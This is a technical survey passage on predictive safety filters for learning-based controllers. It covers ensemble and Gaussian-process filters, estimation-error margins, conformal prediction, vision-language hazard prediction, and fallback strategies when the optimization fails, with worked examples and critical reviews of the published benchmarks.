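Each enclosure includes states that the machine cannot reach, and the next enclosure is computed as if it could. An ellipsoid around a six-dimensional box must be about 2.4 times as wide as the box. The terms with r also make the error bound grow faster as it gets larger. Suppose a system has one state variable, h is linear and leaves errors unchanged, βσ is 0.01 and L₂ is 0.2. The error bound is 0.07 after five steps, 0.26 after ten and 1.87 after twenty, even though each prediction from a known state is accurate to 0.01.

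Feedback along the plan slows this growth. Koller and colleagues also derive a version that linearizes the learned prediction, so that the term proportional to r depends on how fast the uncertainty changes rather than how fast g does. Both versions require the designer to choose values for the smoothness constants. Values that are too small invalidate the bound, and values that are too large leave the filter with few feasible plans.

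### Ensembles of neural networks

A standard Gaussian process makes predictions using a matrix with one row for every measurement, so it becomes slow with large data sets. Neural networks handle them better, but filters that use neural networks rely on assumptions about the networks instead of the smoothness theorem. The usual model is a probabilistic ensemble, in which each of several networks predicts an average next state and the size of the noise. Disagreement between the averages serves as a sign that the networks lack data.

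*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced a predictive safety filter called X-MPSC. It plans one input sequence and calculates a tube for each of the five networks in its ensemble. All five tubes must stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set. The method starts from 8,000 steps of data recorded under a simple safe controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps per second.

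Gronauer and colleagues compared X-MPSC with five reinforcement learning methods that discourage or correct unsafe actions. They used four simulated tasks: a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone with 12 state variables. X-MPSC had far fewer violations than most of the other methods, though one matched it on the drone. Its final reward was slightly below that of the best-performing baseline, which penalized violations.

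Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20 percent, reduced violations about tenfold without lowering the reward. The pendulum then had no violations and the drone almost none. The baselines had no such model, so these results show the value of prior knowledge more than the value of the ensemble.

In a further study on the pendulum, larger ensembles led to fewer violations, while longer horizons led to more. A longer horizon relies on predictions further ahead, where the networks are less accurate.

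Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, argue that X-MPSC lacks protection against model exploitation, in which the optimizer picks a plan because the networks are wrong about it. Their filter, UPSi, accepts a plan only where the networks agree sufficiently. It calculates the ratio

noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

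and requires the average over the state variables to exceed a threshold. With one state variable and a threshold of 0.9, the variance between the networks may be at most a ninth of the noise variance. The test is relative, so a noisier system permits more disagreement.

They compared the two filters on the pendulum, the cart-pole and the drone, with eight random seeds each. Both filters protected an agent trained by model-based policy optimization, a method that lets the agent practise on short simulated runs from the learned model. UPSi had substantially fewer violations than X-MPSC, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and its reward was on a par with that of the same agent without a filter. The table gives the share of training steps at which each filter found no plan, and the range across seeds in the share of actions it changed during evaluation.

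| Task | No plan, UPSi | No plan, X-MPSC | Actions changed, UPSi | Actions changed, X-MPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% |
| Cart-pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% |

UPSi thus found plans more often even though it intervened more. On the drone it changed nearly every action, though many of the changes may have been tiny. The comparison somewhat favours UPSi, because Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned its settings on these tasks but kept the published settings for X-MPSC. They did so even though they had moved the goal away from the cart's starting point.

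### Whether disagreement measures error

The main objection to both filters is that networks can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five networks learn a car's braking from data recorded on dry roads, and the state does not include whether the road is wet. On a wet road, all five will predict the same deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and be wrong. A Gaussian process would make the same mistake, but the assumption that failed, that g is a fixed function of the state and input, is at least explicit in its theorem.

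Gronauer and colleagues assume that the ensemble is accurate enough for its tubes to capture the real trajectory, which they call a very strong assumption, and argue informally that the filter is then safe. Their guarantee depends on this assumption, and they give no probability that it holds. Their formula also uses each network's predicted covariance directly as the shape of the ellipsoid. Taken literally, this gives a region of one standard deviation, which for four state variables contains only about 9 percent of a normal distribution after one step.

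Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the system can reach under bounded noise, and their proof includes the linearization error that X-MPSC leaves out. But the proof assumes that wherever the networks agree sufficiently, their average prediction is correct and they do not underestimate the noise. It therefore shows that accurate one-step predictions give accurate tubes and leaves open whether agreement implies accuracy. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that agreement does imply accuracy if the networks are large enough to represent the dynamics.

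That condition conflicts with the need to solve the optimization quickly. Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons per hidden layer because larger networks made the optimization too slow, and the networks in the UPSi benchmarks had 16. Networks this small may all smooth over a sudden loss of grip in the same way, and so their predictions may agree.

The best evidence of calibration comes from Frauenknecht and colleagues, who simulated 100,000 cart-pole trajectories and found that the predicted sets consistently contained them. If all 100,000 stayed inside, the true rate of escape is below about 0.003 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, this bound applies to only one starting state and one sequence of inputs. The networks had 64 neurons per layer and were trained on 30,000 runs. The calculation used the true noise bound and smoothness constants, and it assumed that the model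 was in its region of agreement, which is in dispute.

The benchmarked version of UPSi used a simpler tube that omitted the linearization error and feedback, and it applied the agreement test only to the centre of the tube. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees. They sized the tube to contain 95 percent of the networks' predicted distribution for the cart-pole, 70 percent for the pendulum and 40 percent for the drone. The drone's low violation count cannot be evidence that its tube contained the real trajectories, because the networks' predicted distribution placed 60 percent of outcomes outside it.

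A designer could test an ensemble more directly by recording how often the real next state falls inside the predicted region on held-out data. The result would apply only to the states and inputs in that data, so the designer would have to repeat the test as the learning agent explores new ones.

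## State estimation error and learned perception

Most of the filters described so far plan from the machine's exact state, but real machines usually have to estimate it. A position sensor gives a noisy position and no speed, and with a camera, software must work out position and speed from the image.

### Why a wrong state differs from a wrong model

With a perfect sensor, a model error has no effect at the start of each plan, but its effect builds up over later steps. An estimation error is present from the start, and the filter cannot detect it. Suppose the cart's position estimate can be wrong by up to 0.3 in either direction, while its speed is known exactly. A cart that appears to be at 9.7 may already be touching the wall at p = 10, so every planned position must stay at or below 9.7.

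If the speed estimate can also be wrong by 0.1, the real cart can move another 0.1 ahead of its planned position at every step. The planning limit i steps ahead is then 9.7 − 0.1i, which is 9.4 after three steps and 8.7 after ten. From an estimated state of (5, 2), the nominal filter let the cart coast. A filter that allows for the position error alone has to brake at −0.15, and one that allows for both errors has to brake at −0.3.

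*A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that the extra tightening for estimation error applies only to the state constraints. The controller computes its input from the estimate, so the input does not depend on the unknown part of the state.

These margins protect the cart as long as the filter finds a plan, but they don't ensure that it will find one at the next step. Suppose the cart is at (7, 2) and the sensor reads 0.3 too low. The filter starts from the estimate (6.7, 2) and plans full braking, which would take the cart through (8.7, 1) to (9.7, 0) and just meet the limit. The cart brakes and moves to (9, 1), as the model predicts from its true state. If the sensor now reads 0.3 too high, the new estimate is (9.3, 1). The next estimated position will then be 10.3 whatever the filter does, so no plan meets the limit.

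The old plan is still safe, because it brings the real cart to rest at exactly 10. But the estimate has jumped 0.6 further than predicted, so the shifted plan no longer starts at the estimate. A filter that works with estimates therefore needs to bound both the estimate's error and how far the estimate can jump.

### An output-feedback filter step by step

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, built a predictive safety filter around both bounds, which they took from work by Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer on robust output-feedback MPC. "Output feedback" means the controller receives only some noisy measurements y instead of the full state. To their knowledge, theirs was the first predictive safety filter for this case.

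Their filter starts with an observer, an algorithm that runs the model alongside the machine and corrects it with each measurement:

x̂(k+1) = f(x̂(k), u(k)) + L(x̂(k), u(k), y(k)).

Here x̂ is the estimate, and the correction L is zero when the measurement is what the model predicted. The designer must show that the correction shrinks the error at a known rate. If e(k) bounds the error at step k, the next bound is

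e(k+1) = ρe(k) + c,

where ρ is less than 1 and c covers the worst disturbance and measurement noise in one step. For example, with ρ = 2/3 and c = 0.1, an initial bound of 0.9 falls to 0.7, then to 0.57, and eventually settles at 0.3.

This bound can be computed before the machine runs. Brunke and colleagues also calculate a second bound from the latest measurement and a third from a moving horizon estimator, which searches for the recent trajectory that best fits the last M measurements. The filter uses the smallest of the three.

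Each plan then has to account for two distances. The first, e_i, is the possible distance between the real state and the estimate, i steps ahead. The second, s_i, is the possible distance between the future estimate and the planned state. It follows

s_(i+1) = ρ_s s_i + σ(e_i) + c_s,

where ρ_s is the rate at which feedback pulls the estimate back to the plan, and c_s covers disturbances. The term σ(e_i) covers the jumps, since a larger estimation error allows a larger correction when the next measurement arrives. The filter accepts a plan only if every real state within e_i of every estimate within s_i of the plan satisfies the constraints. Among these plans, it picks the one whose applied input, including the feedback, is closest to u_L.

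The safety theorem requires the following:

- The disturbances and measurement noise stay within a known bound.
- The observer and the feedback shrink errors at the assumed rates throughout the permitted set.
- The initial error bound is correct, and the first optimization problem has a solution.
- In the terminal set, a known controller keeps the real state within the constraints despite both kinds of error.

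If the problem has a solution, the real state lies within the two distances of the plan, so it satisfies the constraints. If the next problem has no solution, the filter plans with a shorter horizon, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter for nonlinear systems does. The old planned state x_1 is a valid starting point for the shorter plan because s_1 already allows for the jump in the estimate. If the terminal set is also invariant under the growth of both errors, the problem stays solvable at the full horizon.

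Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated mass with a nonlinear spring and a damper. The sensor measured only position, and each disturbance and noise term could be as large as 0.01. The filter planned 40 steps of 0.25 seconds ahead, and the estimator used the previous 10 steps. The mass started at position 0.79, moving at 0.7 per second towards a limit of 0.85. At that speed, it would reach the limit in less than a tenth of a second. The proposed input, a sine wave, violated the constraints immediately without the filter, but the filtered system respected them for all 60 steps.

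The test was easy for the observer because the initial estimate was exactly right. The error bound in the plan has a contraction factor of 0.74 per step, so it would take five steps to grow from zero to 78 percent of its final size. The published trajectories also show the estimated state rather than the real one. The run illustrates the theorem, but without a comparison to a filter that ignores estimation error, it doesn't show how much the additional margin matters.

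Later work on related filters reduces what the designer has to know. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) needs only a one-sided error bound. For the cart, only a sensor that reads too low can lead to hitting the wall, since one that reads too high just makes the filter restrict the agent more than necessary. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) simulate a fixed backup controller from the estimated state and surround the simulated path with an envelope that contains the real path. Assuming bounded measurement noise and an exact model, they prove that a safe input within the machine's limits always exists.

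### Turning past errors into a margin

Nobody can derive a bound on the estimation error for a typical camera system. A neural network that locates pedestrians may be accurate to a few centimetres in daylight but wrong by metres in glare, and it may fail to detect a pedestrian. No equation describes how its error depends on the scene, but engineers can record how large the error has been.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a margin. To cover the next error with probability 1 − δ, an engineer sorts the n past errors in increasing order and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 errors and δ = 5 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest error.

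The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If the new error is sorted by size with the 99 old ones, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the margin. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how the neural network works, though an inaccurate network gets a large margin.

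The 95 percent is an average over possible data sets. With 99 independent errors, about 44 percent of data sets give a margin that covers less than 95 percent of future errors, although usually not by much. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found the same problem in experiments, where the predictors met the target on average but many individual ones missed it. A designer with only one data set can ask for a guarantee that also limits the chance of getting a margin that covers too few errors, but this requires a larger margin.

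*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses these margins in an MPC planner. A neural network predicts where pedestrians will walk, and the planner keeps the car at least the safety distance plus the margin away from each predicted position. A safety filter could use the same constraint with its own objective. To cover a run of T steps, the method divides the permitted failure probability by T, which requires much more data. For a 5 percent failure probability over 30 steps, the margin is finite only with at least 599 recorded trajectories.

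In tests in the CARLA driving simulator, the planner controlled a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The network was trained on 1,000 recorded trajectories, the margins were computed from 1,500, and 100 were used for testing. The planner replanned twice a second over a five-second horizon. The car violated the safety distance in one of the 100 test runs, and the target allowed five.

The theorem assumes that the optimization has a solution at every step. In the CARLA test, Lindemann and colleagues softened the pedestrian constraint to ensure this, because their model of the car differed from the simulator's. They also computed the margins for 30 steps, although each run had 60, and used the smallest margin found for each prediction distance. The low violation rate is therefore good evidence for the planner as built, but the theorem does not strictly cover that planner. *Recursively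 Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) later addressed how to keep the optimization solvable.

### When the controller changes the data

Lindemann and colleagues also assume that pedestrians do not react to the car. If pedestrians do react, a new margin changes how the car drives, which changes how they walk, so the recorded errors no longer represent the new ones. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift.

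Exchangeability can fail even if nobody reacts. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes that a controller takes the system to states that differ from those in its recorded data. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on drives by a cautious human, then install it in a car whose agent drives close to the limits. The car now encounters more obstacles at short range and high speed, where the detector's errors may be larger.

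In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, using a predictor that did not model this reaction. A fixed margin of about 0.54, also computed without accounting for the reaction, was meant to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90 percent of runs but did so in almost none.

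Recomputing the margin from new data after every episode also failed at first, because each margin described the pedestrian's response to the previous plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add a correction,

new margin = margin from the latest data + β × (change in the car's plan),

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to a change in the car's inputs. Starting from a very large margin, this rule kept coverage at the 90 percent target while the margin shrank to about 0.78.

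The method needs a valid initial margin and a trustworthy β, which is difficult to establish for people. It also used 1,000 runs per episode. In a second simulation, a safety filter guided a drone among five others, and the margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1, but the three simpler rules tested there caused no collisions either. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones having been trained to avoid collisions, so the test does not show that the correction was needed.

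### Constraints inferred from images

A margin around an object's position helps little if the danger comes from what the object is about to do. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loose ceiling fixture. The floor beneath it is clear, so a filter that uses only the current positions of obstacles would let a robot walk under it.

Their system uses a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, to predict what is likely to happen. For the fixture, the vision-language model predicts a time interval in which the fixture may come loose. A simple physical model then computes where the fixture would fall for up to 17 possible release times. For stacks of boxes and falling dominoes, the vision-language model predicts the objects' movements directly.

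Kim and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the margin. They take the largest scaled position error in each of 1,000 calibration runs, over every listed object and time, so a single margin covers the whole run. They add the object's size and the spread of the predictions to get the region the object might occupy. The filter then changes the robot's acceleration as little as necessary so that the robot can still brake without entering any of these regions. It checks one fixed braking manoeuvre instead of optimizing a backup plan.

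They tested the system on a simulated four-legged robot, with 150 episodes per method.

| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Full system | 99.3% |
| Full system without the conformal margin | 98.7% |
| Same braking check, using current obstacle positions | 43.3% |
| Learned navigation policy without a filter | 37.3% |

The large difference comes from predicting the event. In one run, the robot started braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture fell. The filter that used current positions had little chance of preventing a collision in such a case, because it added an object to its map only once the object's lowest point was 0.55 metres above the floor. The conformal margin prevented just one more collision in 150 episodes, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence of its value. An episode also counted as safe if the robot stopped and never reached its goal.

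Kim and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 95 percent, every listed object stays inside its predicted region at every listed time. This guarantee holds even if the vision-language model is inaccurate. If the model was often wrong in the calibration runs, the margin is larger. If it gave no valid prediction in 50 or more of the 1,000 runs, the margin is infinite and the filter treats the whole floor as occupied.

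The proof requires new scenes to be exchangeable with the calibration scenes. In an unfamiliar building, where the model may make new kinds of mistakes, the robot's safety depends on the model being right. The proof also assumes that the list of objects is complete, their sizes are known, and the robot does not disturb them. It does not cover the times between those listed or show that the robot can always respond. If no valid prediction remains, the robot makes an emergency response that Kim and colleagues do not claim is safe.

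In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) uses neural networks that take the robot's current observation and produce a safety function, which an MPC controller can use as a terminal constraint. The function equals the measured distance to the nearest obstacle minus a learned correction for the robot's motion. Because the correction can never be negative, a network error cannot make a position inside a detected obstacle count as safe.

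The network can still underestimate the correction. If a robot is 2 metres from a wall and needs 3 metres to stop, a learned correction of 1 metre makes its state look safe. In Derajić's simulations and hardware experiments on ground and aerial robots, the learned functions prevented collisions better than geometric and hand-designed methods, especially with short horizons and moving obstacles.

### Hazards the sensor has not seen

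All these methods need the hazard to appear in the data in some form. Kim and colleagues explicitly exclude objects missing from their list, and Derajić's guarantee covers only the obstacles the robot has detected. Adding a margin around detected objects does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector missed or who is standing behind a van.

A filter can guard against hidden hazards by treating unseen space as occupied. Every plan must then end at rest within the visible free space, which limits speed. If the car from the first section can see 40 metres ahead and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its top safe speed is 25.3 metres per second. If a hidden object could approach at 2 metres per second, the limit falls to 23.4 metres per second. Kim and colleagues build on an earlier method of this kind, OcclusionCBF, which checks the braking manoeuvre against every place that a hidden moving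 obstacle could reach.

If nothing in the environment moves, this rule also preserves the feasibility proof, because new images can only add free space and the old plan remains valid. The proof fails if the detector marks space as free and later finds an obstacle there, because the car may then be travelling too fast to stop, leaving the filter with no valid plan.

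## What happens when the optimization fails

A newly detected obstacle is one of several reasons a filter can reach the end of a control period without a usable plan. The table lists four kinds of failure and shows, for each, whether the rest of the last good plan can still protect the machine.

| Failure | Does the last plan still protect the machine? |
|---|---|
| No plan exists from the current state. | Only if every disturbance has stayed within the assumed bound |
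| A plan exists, but the solver does not find it. | Yes, under the same condition |
| The solver runs out of time. | Yes, if the next stored input is ready to apply |
| The solver returns a plan that slightly violates a constraint. | Yes, if the filter notices the violation and rejects the new plan |

A solver for a nonlinear problem can stop without finding a plan even though one exists. For example, it may search only for paths to the left of an obstacle when the only feasible path is to the right. The formulation can also exclude safe inputs. The quadrotor filter in *FastBridge* (2026) enforces constraints that are stricter than the safety condition they represent, so its problem may have no solution even when a safe input exists. The filter then applies a backup policy.

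In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) flew a simulated quadrotor along figure-eight paths using an ordinary predictive controller, not a safety filter. In 50 flights, the controller needed its fallback on 4,793 of 50,000 steps, or 9.6 percent. The solver classed the problem as infeasible on 3,743 of these steps and reached its iteration limit on 925. On the other 125, it returned a plan marked as successful, but the plan failed a separate check.

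All 50 flights finished because a simple linear controller took over each time the optimization failed. In a second set of 50 flights, the predictive controller used this fallback on 5.7 percent of steps, but never when it received the path in advance.

Failures are more serious when people are nearby. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) tested a filter based on barrier functions on robots that share a space with humans. Across four scenarios, all 466 safety violations began within a second after the filter's constraints contradicted each other, although only 1.9 to 3.3 percent of all time steps came that soon after such a conflict. In more than half of the violations, the robot was not moving towards the other party at the start.

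### Following the last good plan

The linear scheme that Wabersich and Zeilinger published in 2018 handles a failed optimization as follows:

1. If the solver finds a plan of N steps, the filter applies the first input and stores the plan.
2. If it finds none, the filter applies the next stored input, plus the feedback that keeps the machine close to the plan.
3. When the stored inputs run out, the terminal controller takes over until the solver succeeds again.

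This procedure works even if the terminal safe set is not invariant. Suppose the cart's designers know only one safe manoeuvre: braking fully for two steps from (7, 2) to stop at the wall. Their terminal set then contains only the state (7, 2), which the cart leaves as soon as it brakes. With N = 2, a cart at (3, 2) can reach (7, 2) by coasting through (5, 2). One step later, at (5, 2), no two-step plan ends at (7, 2), because even full braking takes the cart to position 8. The fallback follows the earlier plan and coasts to (7, 2), and the terminal controller then stops the cart safely.

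To prove that the procedure is safe in general, let k be the last step at which the solver found a plan. As long as every disturbance stays in the assumed set W, the feedback keeps the real state within the tube around that plan. All the constraints hold inside the tube, so the machine is safe for the next N − 1 steps. The plan ends far enough inside S_f that the real state is also in S_f after N steps. From there, the terminal controller can satisfy the constraints forever, by the definition of a safe set. If the solver finds a new plan, the same argument applies to it.

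The proof covers any solver failure, whether the problem has no solution, the solver misses one that exists, or it times out. It also covers a machine that starts at a state in S_f from which the planner finds no solution, because the terminal controller takes over immediately.

After one failure, Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter solves the problem again with a horizon of N − 1 instead of replaying the stored inputs. After two failures in a row it uses N − 2, and so on. If the model is exact, the rest of the old plan satisfies the constraints of the shorter problem. The solver may find a plan that starts closer to the agent's command, so the agent keeps some influence. In the cart example, the one-step problem at (5, 2) has the solution 0.

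This version gives less protection against a faulty solver because it needs the solver to succeed on the shorter problem. When the model has errors, the proof corrects the old plan with a steering controller, but it doesn't require the designer to compute that controller. If the solver fails again, the filter has only the uncorrected inputs, which the theorem does not cover. A designer who wants protection from solver failures in a nonlinear system therefore has to build the steering controller too. Filters with a fixed backup policy avoid this problem. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes one example, model predictive shielding, in which a failed check triggers the backup policy.

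Neither version guarantees safety after a disturbance larger than the bound. The earlier tube, designed for pushes of up to 0.1, allowed the cart to rest at 9.9. A push of 0.3 would move it from there to 10.2 before braking could take effect. A fallback can still be the most sensible action, but the proof no longer applies. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) states that its fallback supplies an input when the optimization fails but does not extend the safety guarantee to those cases.

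### Why soft constraints may not bring the system back

A filter can make its state constraints soft so that its optimization has a solution from every state. The cart's limit p ≤ 10 becomes p ≤ 10 + ξ, where the slack ξ is zero or positive and is penalized in the objective. The input limits stay hard because a motor cannot exceed them, but they never rule out a solution because some permitted input always exists.

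If the slack and the agent's command share one objective, a quadratic penalty on the slack adds very little for small violations, so the filter may break a limit slightly to follow the agent. Dao and colleagues used such a penalty on the quadrotor's tilt, and point out that it can permit violations even when a plan with no violations exists. An exact penalty, which grows in proportion to the violation and has a large enough weight, prevents this.

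The filter can also work in two steps, first finding the smallest total slack, then fixing the slacks and choosing the plan whose first input is closest to u_L. This gives the same result as the hard constraints whenever they allow a plan. When no such plan exists, however, Wabersich and Zeilinger explain in their 2021 paper that this method may not return the system to a state where one does.

For example, suppose a robot on a straight line can move up to 1 metre per step. Positions strictly between −1 and 1 are forbidden, and the terminal set runs from 1.5 to 2. The robot is at −1. To reach the terminal set, it must land inside the forbidden stretch at least once, which requires a total slack of at least 1. With a horizon of four steps, it can cross immediately, through −1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, or wait for one step, through −1, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Both plans have a total slack of 1. If the solver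 returns the waiting plan every time, the robot stays at −1 forever, where it breaks no constraint but the original filter still has no feasible plan.

The shifted plan has less total slack than the old one only if the current state already violates a constraint. When all the violations lie in the future, shifting leaves the total unchanged. Filters based on barrier functions have a similar problem. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that relaxing its safety constraint does not guarantee a return to the safe set, and adds a separate recovery constraint.

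### Predictive control barrier functions

Wabersich and Zeilinger's solution is to tighten the soft limits along the plan and to put a barrier function on its last state. At each step, the filter first calculates

h_PB(x) = minimum of α_f ξ_N + ‖ξ_0‖ + … + ‖ξ_(N−1)‖

over all plans that obey the model and the input limits and satisfy

c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i for i = 0, …, N−1, and h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N.

Here c(x) ≤ 0 is the real state constraint. The tightening Δ_i is zero at the current state and grows with every step of the plan. The terminal barrier function h_f is zero or negative inside S_f. In a region around S_f, some permitted input lowers h_f at every step. The weight on the terminal slack is α_f.

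The filter then solves a second problem, with the slacks fixed, to find the plan whose first input is closest to u_L. The first problem does not involve u_L, so the filter can solve it while the agent is still choosing its action.

If the limits in the robot example tighten by 0.05 metres per step, crossing immediately now takes a total slack of 1.15, whereas postponing the violation by staying at −1 for a step takes 1.30. The robot therefore crosses immediately.

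The example also shows that recovery can involve deliberately violating a constraint. If the robot could have waited at −1 indefinitely, staying there might have been better than crossing the forbidden stretch. In that case, the designer should include that position in the terminal set so that the filter does not force the robot to leave it.

### Why the slack falls at every step

The proof again shifts the old plan by one step and appends an input from the terminal controller. The total slack changes in three ways:

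- The slack of the old first state drops out.
- Each later state moves one place forward in the plan, where the limit is less strict. With a tightening of 0.05 per step, a state that needed a slack of 0.20 three steps ahead needs only 0.15 when it is two steps ahead.
- If the old plan ended outside S_f, the appended input lowers h_f and hence the terminal slack. The old final state may now need slack of its own under an ordinary constraint, so α_f must be large enough for the terminal reduction to outweigh it. If the plan ended inside S_f, no new slack appears, because every state in S_f meets even the strictest limit.

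The shifted plan has less total slack than the previous plan, unless the total was already zero. The solver minimizes the slack, so the new value of h_PB is no larger than the shifted plan's total. h_PB is therefore itself a control barrier function, and its safe set contains the states where h_PB = 0.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this safe set is asymptotically stable. A system that starts close enough to the set stays close to it, and it converges to the set if no further disturbances occur. The theorem sets no deadline for the return and no fixed limit on the violation along the way. It is therefore useful for limits that a machine can cross and come back from, such as the edge of a lane or a temperature range, but it is of little help after a collision.

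The guarantee holds only where h_PB is at most the threshold α_f γ_f, where γ_f defines the region around S_f in which the terminal barrier function is known to work. Above this threshold, the solver still returns an input, but the slack is not guaranteed to fall, so the filter should raise an alarm. A larger α_f extends the range where the guarantee holds, but too large a value makes the optimization numerically difficult.

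Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on two simulated systems that started outside their limits. The first was an unstable linear system with two state variables, a horizon of 20 steps and limits of ±1. The limits tightened by 0.005 per step, and the safe set still covered almost all permitted states.

The other was a car with a target speed of 5 metres per second, which had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line and within 45 degrees of the road's direction. Its plans covered 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. In both tests, every simulated run returned to the safe set, including runs that started at the edge of the guaranteed region. The runs had no model error, so they confirm the theorem under its own assumptions. Wabersich and Zeilinger did not compare the method with ordinary soft constraints, so the tests do not show how often those would have failed to bring the system back.

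### Recovery with disturbances and a single optimization

Didier and Zeilinger (2025), in *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems*, extended the method to systems with bounded disturbances by adding a tube. If an unusually large disturbance pushes the machine out of its safe set, the machine converges back as long as all later disturbances stay within the bound.

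They also address two drawbacks of the 2021 method. It solves two problems in a row, and it requires the smallest possible slack, which leaves the agent few inputs to choose from. Their version solves one problem, which minimizes the change to the agent's command and requires the total slack to fall by a set amount. If the last plan had a total slack of 10 and the shifted plan has 8, the new plan may have at most 8. A tuning parameter can relax this limit, for example to 9 at a setting of 0.5. If the smallest possible slack were 3, the 2021 method would require 3, leaving the agent much less freedom. The looser limit in their version makes the return slower.

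The limit of 8 comes from the old plan, so it may be impossible to meet after a push larger than the bound. The filter would then have to minimize the slack again to get a new starting value. Didier and Zeilinger minimize it once, at the start of the run. They demonstrated the method in simulations of a spacecraft rendezvous and a lane change.

Two other methods also need only one optimization per step. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the slack calculation with a neural network. For linear systems with convex constraints, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds recovery to a known safe set by solving a quadratic program.

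*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a method that plans the switch to a recovery controller in advance, and tests it on a quadrotor flying as fast as possible around an obstacle of uncertain size. In seven trials, the quadrotor reached the edge of its recoverable region before the planned switch. Switching at that moment worked all seven times. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 65 percent at 95 percent confidence.

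### Accepting and checking a plan

The safety proofs require only a feasible plan at each step. A filter can therefore stop the solver early and use any plan that satisfies the constraints, although a suboptimal plan changes the agent's command more than necessary. But many solvers satisfy the constraints only once they have nearly converged, so after stopping early, the filter has to check that the plan satisfies them before using it.

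Even a finished plan needs a check, because solvers accept small errors in every equation. If each step of a cart's plan has a velocity error of 0.001 in the same direction, the position is wrong by 0.045 after ten steps. The safest check is to simulate the planned inputs on the model from the measured state, ignoring the solver's predicted states, and test the simulated states against the constraints and the terminal set. This takes only N evaluations of the model. A small extra margin in the optimization prevents the check from rejecting plans over rounding errors.

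Dao and colleagues' controller checks the solver's status, looks for non-finite values, and compares each constraint violation with a tolerance, such as 0.001 newtons for a rotor's thrust. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) also checks that the car's planned position never moves backwards along the road. If its solver runs out of time, the car can use a safe trajectory from an earlier stage of the same search, part of the previous plan, or a separate trajectory that stops it.

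### Watchdog timers

A filter cannot check a plan that has not arrived, so a watchdog timer triggers the fallback if no accepted input arrives by a deadline. The timer should run separately from the solver so that a crash does not disable both.

The fallback should apply the next stored input, not repeat the last one. Suppose the cart coasts from (5, 2) to (7, 2), and its stored plan is now to brake twice. If the solver is late and the motor repeats the last input of 0, the cart moves to (9, 2) and can no longer stop before the wall. Sending the whole plan to the motor's own controller can prevent this, because the controller can then apply the next input if no new plan arrives.

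Dao and colleagues measured how long their controller took to compute commands and replayed those delays in a quadrotor simulation. When a command arrived more than 20 milliseconds after the measurement, the quadrotor kept following the previous one. With delays from a desktop computer, the simulation ended early for three of four standard configurations because the quadrotor strayed too far or tilted too much. With delays from a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, it ended early for all four.

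In a small test on an ordinary predictive controller, cutting the solver's limit from 4,000 iterations to 100 eliminated the missed deadlines and the failures they caused. When the solver reached the limit, a linear controller took over in time. This suggests that a prompt fallback can be safer than waiting for the best plan.

Even a safe machine can be useless if it uses its fallback often. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that researchers should report both a robot's collision rate and how often it uses its fallback, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

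### When the machine cannot stop

The robots in that framework first try to brake. If braking fails, they reverse to an earlier state, plan again with more candidate actions, and finally ask a human operator to take control. The framework assumes that a certified braking manoeuvre is available from every state in which the robot is meant to operate. A wheeled robot may satisfy this assumption, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, because it loses lift if it flies too slowly.

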